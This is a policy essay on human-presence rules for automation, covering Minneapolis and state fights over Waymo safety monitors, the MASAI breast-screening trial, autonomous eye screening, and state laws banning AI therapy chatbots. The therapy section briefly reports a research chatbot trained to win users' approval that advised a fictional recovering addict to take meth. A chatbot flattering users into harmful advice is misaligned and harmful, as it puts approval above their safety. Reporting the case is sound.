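It's unclear what the ordinance would have changed. Tabke says that Minnesota law doesn't allow driverless cars, whereas Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, reports that no state law regulates them. If Tabke is right, the ordinance could not have delayed anything until the state legalised the cars, and a state law might then have overridden it. If he is wrong, the ordinance was the only legal obstacle to Waymo. It's also unclear whether cities have the authority to pass such a rule.

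### Massachusetts, New York and the District of Columbia

In Massachusetts, Waymo says it can't offer driverless rides until the state legalises them. The state's economic development secretary, Eric Paley, proposed doing so through the Mass Wins Act, a bill meant to attract investment. He met labour leaders in April and May 2026, and they rejected the idea because it could eliminate union jobs and spread to trucking and public transport. The bill went forward without the clause, and neither chamber added it (Bennett, 2026, *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*).

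The story became public only when the Boston Globe reported it on 30 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, gives a little too much credit to the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. Drivers voted to form the union only in May, as Adame (2026) reported in *‘This affects our income’*, so it was barely established when Paley held his meetings, and other labour groups also took part. Governor Healey could still revive the idea. At a Cambridge council hearing in October, drivers and the Teamsters opposed robotaxis, while the city's disability coordinator, Rachel Tanenhaus, called them "a key to independence" for many people who can't drive (Boston 25 News (2026)).

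In her January 2026 budget, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed letting places such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilots, with a $1 million fee for each company. The proposal left out New York City, where the mayor, the taxi industry and the unions all opposed Waymo (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). She withdrew it in February, citing opposition from "stakeholders, including in the legislature". Two legislators also introduced a bill to ban robotaxis. Companies can still test cars in New York City and Buffalo with a driver inside, so New York already has roughly the rule that Minneapolis wanted. Waymo is now funding a group called A Better Road Forward to argue for legalisation. Its advisers include a former city council speaker and a former head of the state's motor vehicle department (Streetsblog Empire State, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to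 Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

In the District of Columbia, Bill 26-0684 would allow fully driverless taxis. It was still before the council when three unions testified against it on 13 July 2026. Teamsters Local 639 (2026) said that the bill's "so-called 'guardrails'" did nothing for workers. The union also claimed that every state bill to legalise the cars that year had failed, including those in Illinois, Oregon, Maryland and Virginia.

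Resisting driverless cars is easier in these places than it was in Minneapolis, because the law doesn't yet allow the cars and opponents only have to stop a bill. In Minneapolis, opponents had to pass a bill and then find nine votes out of thirteen to override a veto.

### What a monitor would add to the fare

Waymo's claim that the rule was a ban depends on what a monitor costs per ride. If $w$ is the cost of an hour of the monitor's time and $n$ is the number of rides the car gives in that hour, the added cost is

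$$\Delta p = \frac{w}{n}$$

Minneapolis's minimum wage is about $16 an hour, and payroll taxes and insurance might bring the employer's cost to $18. Waymo gives about 500,000 rides a week with about 4,000 cars, or about 18 rides per car per day. Cars in service may average somewhat more, since some of the fleet is probably testing or under repair. Most reports said the monitor would earn minimum wage, but Fox 9 said the pay would be at least the city's minimum rates for rideshare drivers. The council's 2023 pay ordinance, which Wonsley, Chavez and Osman celebrated in their *Fair Drives, Safe Rides Ordinance Victory Joint Statement*, set those rates at $1.40 a mile and $0.51 a minute, though the state later set its own.

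| Assumption | Rides per hour | Added cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the car 24 hours a day, 18 rides | 0.75 | $24 |
| Monitor for 16 hours, still 18 rides | 1.1 | $16 |
| Car runs only in busy hours | 2 | $9 |
| Monitor paid the 2023 rideshare rates for a 5-mile, 15-minute trip | any | about $15 |

A $20 fare would rise by 45% to 120% if passengers paid the whole cost, though Waymo could absorb some of it.

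Companies do exaggerate such costs. During the fight over the 2023 pay rules, a Lyft official said that a $20 trip would cost $40 and that the company would have to stop operating in Minneapolis, the Star Tribune reported. Lyft drivers were still working there in 2026, although under the state's rates instead of the council's. The monitor rule is different because its cost estimate doesn't depend on Waymo's word, and because Lyft was already paying drivers, while a robotaxi company would be paying for labour it had spent years engineering its cars to do without.

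Wonsley said that the ordinance was not a ban and would keep robotaxis and rideshare companies "on a level playing field". It would roughly equalise their labour costs, but a robotaxi also carries expensive sensors and computers, so it would cost more overall and few companies would enter. If one did, each car on the road for 16 hours a day would need nearly three full-time monitors. More likely, the rule would create hardly any monitoring jobs and would protect drivers only by keeping robotaxis away.

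### Whether a monitor makes the car safer

People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. A person monitoring a Waymo from inside the car would have a longer shift and much rarer events to catch. At the crash rates in Waymo's data, someone who did this full time for a whole career would probably never see a serious crash.

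The best-known failure of this arrangement happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Uber car was much less capable than a present-day Waymo, so a monitor in a Waymo has less to correct.

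Even an attentive monitor would often be too slow. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a large SUV near a Santa Monica school, and a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, who wasn't injured. The Los Angeles Times' *California’s Teamsters call for Waymo ban* reported that Waymo's model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. That is the company's estimate, but a monitor would have had to notice the child, decide that the car wasn't reacting and take over in the time a driver needs just to brake.

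Suppose, generously, that monitors prevented every serious crash that Waymos have. Serious crashes run at about 0.01 per million miles for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. If a fraction $f$ of riders switched to human-driven cars because of the higher fare, the rule would reduce serious crashes only when

$$(1-f) \times 0.01 > f \times 0.20,$$

which requires $f$ to be below about 5%. For injury crashes of any severity, where Waymo's rate is 82% below the human rate, the limit is 18%, and it falls to about 10% if monitors prevent half of them. A fare increase of 45% or more would almost certainly drive away more riders than that. The sum changes if those riders take the bus instead.

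The stronger safety argument for drivers is that they could move a car that is stuck. Stalled Waymos blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and Peter Finn of the California Teamsters asks what would happen in an earthquake, when people are evacuating and emergency crews are trying to get through. Union members at the Cambridge hearing said that Waymos had obstructed fire trucks and ambulances. Moving a stuck car doesn't require a driver to react in half a second, and a driver could also see a closed road or a stopped school bus. These are real benefits, but they don't require someone in every car on every trip.

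### Safety, income and bargaining power

The campaigns mix three aims, and a monitor serves each of them poorly. A permit would do more for safety at lower cost. A bill in the Minnesota House of Representatives would have required companies running driverless cars to carry insurance and file a plan for dealing with emergency crews. The state could add crash and mileage reports, a time limit for removing a stalled car, and the power to suspend a company, as California did on freeways. When a car stalls, roadside staff who can reach it quickly would do much of what a monitor does, and a few of them could serve a whole fleet. St. Paul's study is to consider safety, data-sharing and worker protections together, so it could recommend something similar.

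Drivers' income is harder to protect. The pay rules that Minnesota drivers won help only those who still get trips, and they make robotaxis more attractive by raising the price of human-driven rides. A levy on robotaxi rides, paid to drivers who lose work, would cost passengers less than a monitor, which adds $9 to $24 to every ride. A full-time driver who gives two rides an hour gives about 4,000 a year, so a $3 levy on the robotaxi rides that replaced them would raise $12,000 a year. That would be well below the driver's old earnings, but he could also take another job. New York's proposed $1 million fee shows that politicians will consider charging robotaxi companies for entry, although Hochul's plan failed.

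Monitors would have little bargaining power. Almost anyone with a Minnesota licence could do the job, so a company could quickly replace strikers. Even if every monitor walked out, passengers could call an Uber and Waymo could send the cars to another city. Rideshare drivers do the work that the company sells, whereas monitors would have to use their influence to keep the council's support for the rule.

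No low-cost policy replaces the bargaining power drivers have now. A union contract could limit how fast a company brings in robotaxis, as dockworkers' contracts do with cranes, but Waymo has no drivers in its cars for a union to represent. The closest substitute is to give authority to a public body. A city could issue permits that expire every few years, cap the fleet, and reserve places for drivers and disabled passengers on a board that advises on renewal. This would give the people affected more say over Waymo than a monitor would have. But the legislature could take away the city's power to issue permits, and drivers on an advisory board can't withhold anything the company needs.

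### Leverage or lobbying

The unions' victories might be evidence for the structural argument. Governors may have listened to drivers because their states still depend on people to drive, and they may stop listening once cars drive themselves. If so, drivers should resist now, while they still can.

The details mostly fit ordinary interest-group politics. No strike is reported to have forced Healey or Hochul to back down. Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, explained the Massachusetts decision by saying that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". New York's coalition included the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber backs, and Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. The taxi industry also lobbied to protect its business. Waymo spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, which Streetsblog Empire State describes as relatively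 little, while Uber and a group it backs spent more than $15 million on a different issue. The unions may have won partly because Waymo did so little lobbying.

Public opinion may have helped them too. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. In Massachusetts, though, a survey by the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, found that most voters supported wider access to driverless cars (Boston 25 News' *Autonomous vehicles gaining momentum in Massachusetts* (2026)). People can dislike the thought of riding in one and still think others should be allowed to.

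Comparing places also suggests that a city's dependence on human drivers didn't decide whether driverless cars were kept out. When Waymo arrived, Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin depended on human drivers as much as Boston did, but the drivers there couldn't keep it out. The California Teamsters have 250,000 members, but Waymo was still carrying passengers in the state months after they asked regulators to suspend it. Massachusetts and New York differ in their laws, which already keep driverless cars out unless someone changes them.

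Still, drivers' power to lobby depends partly on their leverage as workers. Minnesota's drivers won their pay rules through two years of organising, with help from sympathetic legislators, according to the City of Minneapolis' *Ward 2 updates*. They could organise because they had a common employer to complain about and jobs to defend. If robotaxis take most of the trips, the former drivers will keep their votes, but their union will have fewer members and less money to pressure politicians. Losing influence isn't inevitable, since retired people have a lot of it without anyone needing their work. But retired people are a large group that votes reliably, while former drivers would be scattered across other jobs.

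The drivers also used their influence for their own benefit. That's what unions are for, and immigrant drivers with few other options have a strong claim. But the disabled passengers whom drivers had refused to carry asked for the opposite result. Driving gives a group the power to resist a company or a governor, but doesn't ensure that the group will use that power to help anyone else.

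## AI reading of breast scans and eye images

Rideshare drivers stood to lose trips to Waymo, but radiologists, the doctors who read medical images, have less to fear from AI because most countries have too few of them. AI can already do a large part of their work in breast screening, and a Swedish trial has compared it with the usual method in more than 100,000 women. The harm from waiting is therefore easier to estimate here than for most medical AI.

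### Double reading and interval cancers

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, and small tumours are easy to overlook, so most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, they meet to agree on a result or a third reader decides. If the mammogram still looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. American clinics normally use one reader.

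Programmes judge their readers partly by interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Readers missed some of them on the mammogram, and others grew afterwards. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer, and found visible signs in 37. Better reading could therefore prevent about a third of interval cancers, or more if AI picks up signs that people can't see.

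### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 of them to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10, which were 7% of the total. The program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to finish their own reading before switching the marks on. They were instructed to recall the roughly 1% of women with the very highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

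Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, 29% more than the 262 in the control group. False alarms were similar, at 772 with AI and 765 without it. Radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI, 44% fewer than the 109,692 they made without it.

The main result took another year, because the researchers had to wait two years after each woman's screening for interval cancers to appear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both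 groups.

### Whether AI reduced interval cancers

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, where 82 women had one, compared with 93 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the women in the trial, but it doesn't show that AI would lower the rate elsewhere.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that AI support would pass if the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than with two readers. The ratio of the AI rate to the two-reader rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so AI support narrowly passed.

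To show that AI was better, the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would have had to lie below 1. The trial's data are compatible with AI cutting interval cancers by a third or raising them by almost a fifth. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about four times in ten. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel therefore calls the fall nonsignificant. But in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez treats it as an established gain.

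A trial large enough to settle the question would need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

women in each group, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two interval-cancer rates and the constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.00176 and 0.00155, $n$ comes to about 590,000, so the trial would need eleven times as many women as MASAI had.

Scaled to a million screened women, the trial's results are as follows. The range for interval cancers is based on the absolute difference reported in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

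| Per million women | Two readers | With AI | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 4,960 | 6,370 | about 1,400 more | 450 to 2,500 more |
| Interval cancers | 1,760 | 1,550 | 210 fewer | 700 fewer to 280 more |
| False alarms | 14,470 | 14,550 | 80 more | 1,300 fewer to 1,600 more |
| Readings by a radiologist | 2.07 million | 1.15 million | 0.92 million fewer | not reported |

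The trial therefore gives strong evidence that AI finds more cancers and saves radiologists' time, and only weak evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

### Overdiagnosis

AI support found about 1,400 more cancers per million women but prevented only about 210 interval cancers. The next mammogram would probably have caught most of the others, and finding them early may make treatment easier and more successful. But some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, so surgery or radiotherapy would not benefit her.

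Within two years of screening, doctors had found 420 cancers in the trial's AI group and 355 in the control group. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer, and some of the 65 extra cancers may have been overdiagnosed. Overdiagnosis inflates sensitivity because every harmless cancer counts as a detection. In the worst case, where all 65 were harmless, sensitivity with AI would drop from 80.5% to 76.9%, still slightly above the 73.8% for two readers.

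That worst case is unlikely. AI support didn't increase the detection of low-grade in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are the kind most often suspected of being harmless. Each group had three. More than half of the extra ductal in situ cancers were high-grade, and AI support also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 without it. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, and these often grow slowly. Hernström and colleagues discuss overdiagnosis mainly for in situ cancers, so they may understate it for invasive ones.

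### Where screening programmes stand

Many Swedish regions have started to use AI in screening, and more are likely to join, according to Lund University. In Germany, where the national programme requires two independent radiologists, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without it. The study was not randomised, since radiologists chose whether to use the AI. Italy's mammography screening group and nine other scientific societies have drafted guidance that goes further than the European recommendations, which envisaged AI alongside two radiologists (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*).

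In November 2026, England began inviting women to another trial, EDITH, which will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. It will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two specialists for most mammograms (NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*). In one group AI grades the image before the specialist sees it, and in another AI checks the image afterwards, according to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2026).

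NHS England says that success could free up "hundreds of radiologists and other specialists". England does about 2.1 million screenings a year, which take 4.2 million readings. Cutting readings by 44% would save about 1.85 million a year. At 50 readings an hour, that is 37,000 hours, or the working time of about 23 full-time radiologists. Shared among hundreds of people, it would save each of them two or three hours a week. This would help, but the Royal College of Radiologists expects more than a fifth of breast radiologists to retire by 2030.

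### What holds them back

Much of the delay comes from waiting for evidence. MASAI tested one program on one make of mammography machine in one country, and followed women through only one round of screening. England screens women every three years, whereas Sweden screens them every 18 months to two years, so a cancer that an English reader misses has longer to grow. EDITH uses four AI systems, and its researchers also want to know whether AI causes needless recalls and overdiagnosis. The Dutch government gave a similar reason for caution when it told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that screening always has to balance finding cancer against needless referrals.

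Waiting could still lead to more deaths. English screening prevents about 1,300 deaths a year, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. If AI raised that number in proportion to the gain in sensitivity in Sweden, it would prevent about 120 more. That assumption is generous, because most of the extra cancers were small and the next screening would have caught many of them. About 3,000 more women would also get a cancer diagnosis each year, at least at first, and if one in ten of those cancers were harmless, 300 women a year would be treated unnecessarily. So a three-year wait might lead to up to about 350 additional deaths or none, and EDITH should help to show which. By then the software that MASAI tested will be about ten years old, a drawback of trials that take this long.

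Computer systems are another obstacle. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, calls connecting AI software to a region's existing systems a "rather low bar". This is harder in England, where each hospital trust has to test a tool from scratch and build its own image database. The UK government's *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening* says that 90% of AI tools are stuck in pilots for this reason, and that the computer work can cost up to £3.5 million per study. A shared platform should be ready for research in 2027.

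Payment matters most in the United States. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, says health systems are hard to persuade to adopt AI because its cost is not reimbursed (Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*). A European programme that goes from two readers to one can pay for the software out of the time it saves, but an American clinic already uses one reader per scan, who would still have to read every image.

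Doctors also worry about being sued. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. In MASAI, radiologists declined to recall about 400 of the 655 women with the very highest scores. They were probably right in most cases, but each decision left a record that a lawyer could use. Fear of lawsuits could lead radiologists to recall more women than they think they should.

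Of these causes, only professional opposition is plainly resistance, and there is little of it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomed EDITH and objected only to treating it as a substitute for hiring. Stamatia Destounis, who chairs the American College of Radiology's breast imaging commission, said Europe might consider dropping double reading. Berg called MASAI "an excellent use case" but said American patients and doctors were "not yet ready" for AI without a radiologist's oversight.

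Some legal rules are harder to classify. American federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and Germany requires two readers. These are human-presence rules, but governments wrote them to ensure quality before a machine could do the job. Keeping them becomes resistance once good evidence shows that a reader adds nothing. Germany's second reader may be close to that point. AuntMinnieEurope reported that Alexander Katalinic, an epidemiologist who worked on the German study, already considers it justifiable to drop human double reading when AI is used. No randomised trial has yet tested screening without any human reader.

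### Eye screening without a clinician

Software already screens patients for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician looking at the images first. In this condition, diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye, often without symptoms until sight is at risk. Guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, but many patients miss them because these require a separate appointment with a specialist. With an autonomous system, a clinic assistant photographs the eyes during an ordinary visit, and within minutes the software either refers the patient to an eye doctor or advises another test in a year.

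In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy in eye images. It was the first AI the agency allowed to make a diagnosis by itself. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 primary care patients, found that IDx-DR caught 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. Missing about one case in eight would be a serious fault if every patient otherwise saw a good eye doctor.

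Most of the patients in the next trial did not. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI examination at the clinic or to a referral to an eye doctor and some education. All of the AI group completed the examination, but only 22% of the others did. A rough measure of a screening method is

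$$\text{share of disease found} = \text{share examined} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

Referral would find 22% of cases even if eye doctors never missed one. The AI would find about 87%, assuming it works as well in young people as in adults. In the AI group, 64% of people with a bad result then went to an eye doctor, which still leaves AI well ahead. A completion rate of 100% is unlikely outside a trial. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that sells the system, took part in both studies.

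Faster results also lead more patients to follow up on referrals. In Rwanda, 51.5% of patients who needed a referral did so when they got the AI's result immediately, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade their images (*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*).

Despite these results, adoption has been slow. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) counted only about 15,000 bills for AI eye examinations in a large database of American insurance claims up to mid-2023, five years after authorisation. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, so use was very low, though it has probably grown since.

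No law barred the software, and no union campaigned against it. American insurers had no billing code for the eye examination until 2021, and Medicare, the public insurance for older people, then paid around $45. If the camera, software and staff time cost a clinic $15,000 a year (an invented figure), it would need about 333 paid examinations a year to break even. A small practice may not have that many diabetic patients. The examination also takes up time in a busy visit, some images are too poor to grade, and the software looks for only one disease, while an eye doctor would also check for glaucoma. Liability was less of a problem than for mammograms because the company accepted responsibility for the software's mistakes.

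If clinics adopt a machine slowly even when the law allows it to work alone, lifting a rule that requires a human will help fewer people than the machine's trial results suggest. Estimates of the cost of resistance based on those results will then be too high.

### Doctor plus AI against AI alone

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, had two radiologists and an AI assess the same mammograms. Compared with the two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers and AI alone found 2% fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore increased the number of cancers found by about 6%. "AI alone" describes only the initial reading, since two radiologists still met to decide whether to recall the women the AI flagged. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection from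 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women screened.

In two studies outside screening programmes, doctors compared less well with AI. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, those with ordinary references scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

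Doctors can also trust AI too much. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% when the suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that working together tended to help when the human was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. If this holds for mammograms, a human reader's contribution will shrink as the software improves, and might eventually become negative. MASAI may have avoided some of this because the radiologists read the image first, already knew how risky it was likely to be, and had the authority to reject the AI's suggestion.

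### Skill loss after AI exposure

People who rely on AI to read medical images may also become worse at reading them. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after doctors started using it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

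That loss is serious if it is real and lasting. An earlier American study by Douglas Corley and colleagues linked each extra percentage point in a doctor's detection rate to a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination. A 6-point fall would correspond to a risk about 20% higher.

AI may not have caused the whole fall. The study was not randomised, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. It covered only 19 doctors, all experienced. The centres also did 1,382 colonoscopies after AI arrived, compared with 795 before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Since AI usually increases detection, this suggests that the patients or the workload had changed.

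MASAI also provides a small check on whether using AI dulls radiologists' skills. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people read with AI and without it. If using AI had dulled their skills, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and AI would have looked better than it was. In the control group, they found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women among the first 80,000 in the trial and, by subtraction, about 4.5 among the rest. The later rate is based on fewer than 60 cancers, and the drop could easily be chance, so the trial neither confirms nor rules out skill loss.

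### What a radiologist's role protects

Losing the skill of reading scans unaided matters most if someone has to notice when the machine is wrong. A fault in the software would affect every clinic that uses it. A programme whose radiologists could no longer read unaided might discover the problem only when interval cancers rose, two or three years later. The autonomous eye systems already have this weakness, because removing the clinician also removes any continual feedback, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes.

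This is a safety benefit for patients, though, and mostly not a structural one. Radiologists don't decide whom a state imprisons, and women's influence over the health service doesn't come from the people who read their mammograms. Radiologists' scarcity gives them leverage over hospitals, but they use it mainly for pay and conditions. Their structural value comes from their professional duty to the patient. A hospital that wanted to save money by raising the threshold for recalls would need its radiologists to cooperate, and they could refuse or go public, whereas a hospital that used AI alone could change a setting.

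MASAI kept most of that protection. The AI took over most of the second reader's task, but radiologists kept the authority to decide on recalls and used it often. Somebody still has to choose the score above which a mammogram gets two readers. If a programme left that choice to the software's vendor, it would give away some of the radiologists' authority even though they would still be reading the scans.

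Keeping one human reader also seems cheap. According to Katalinic, simulations suggest that workload could fall by up to 57% if no human read the normal images, compared with the 44% reduction in MASAI. The two figures come from different programmes, but the gap is about 13% of the original readings. In England that would be about 550,000 readings a year, or the time of seven full-time radiologists, which is a small price for having a doctor look at 2.1 million women's scans. The same requirement for eye screening in Rwanda would do much more harm, because some patients would lose their chance of treatment while they waited for a human to grade the images.

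## AI therapy and prescribing under laws that reserve care for humans

American clinics may use software to check diabetic patients' eyes without a clinician looking at the images. But Illinois bars software from giving therapy, and by late 2026 several other states had similar laws. Utah instead began testing an AI that renews prescriptions.

### The Illinois law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. Nobody may offer or advertise therapy in the state, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and finding referrals, and they need a client's written consent before AI records or transcribes a session. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but it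 may not make decisions by itself, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Its definition of therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy, but only in a clinical or professional setting. It's therefore unclear whether the ban covers ChatGPT, which many people use for emotional support although its maker doesn't sell it as therapy. The ban clearly affected companies that built products for therapy. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Illinois residents who downloaded one such app, Ash, got a message complaining that the law had banned apps like it and left unregulated chatbots alone.

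The Act's stated purpose is to protect patients from unqualified providers, though MeriTalk SLG also lists preserving mental health jobs among its aims. When the regulator announced the Act, it cited a chatbot that had advised a fictional recovering addict to take a small hit of meth. Researchers had trained that chatbot to win users' approval as an experiment, so its advice shows what such training can do but is little evidence of how therapy apps behave. Real cases also worried lawmakers, including that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after becoming obsessed with a companion chatbot.

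### Other states in late 2026

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *AI In Psychotherapy* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Sheppard, shows that "ban" is too strong for some of them.

| State | Main rule on AI therapy |
|---|---|
| Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont | Only a qualified professional may provide therapy |
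| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI therapy chatbots or claim that AI can provide therapy |
| Colorado | Companies may not present AI as a therapist, and health plans may not pay for AI therapy from 2027 |
| Tennessee | Companies may not present AI as a therapist |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots are legal if they disclose that they are AI |
| California | No ban, after a veto |

California's bill, SB 903, passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, saying its definitions were so broad that they would harm legitimate clinical tools. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, plans to reintroduce it.

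Associations of psychologists and therapists backed the bill, as did the National Union of Healthcare Workers. Supporters argued that it would protect consumers and keep AI from displacing licensed professionals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026). A group that wants to protect its jobs can still be right about a danger to its clients, so its motive is a reason to check the safety evidence rather than dismiss it.

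### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known trial is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), in which Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot they built at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

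After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 without it, on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a therapist.

Comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to make the treatment look more effective, partly because people who expect treatment soon may put off looking for other help. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. That is about one intervention for every four users. At that rate, an app with a million users would need about 260,000 interventions over a similar period. The trial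 is therefore good evidence for a supervised chatbot but weaker evidence for an unsupervised one.

Older trials had similar results. Kathleen Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2017) found that depression fell more among students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks than among students who got an e-book. Han Li and colleagues (2023) pooled 15 randomised trials and found moderate reductions in depression and distress, but no clear gain in overall well-being.

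Few trials compare a chatbot with a human therapist. Liana Spytska (2025) ran one with 104 Ukrainian women who had anxiety disorders. Over eight weeks, anxiety fell by 45% to 50% in the group that saw therapists and by 30% to 35% in the group that used a chatbot, depending on the scale. The therapy group had three one-hour sessions a week, far more than most patients get, so the gap may be smaller when therapy is weekly.

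### Harm from general chatbots

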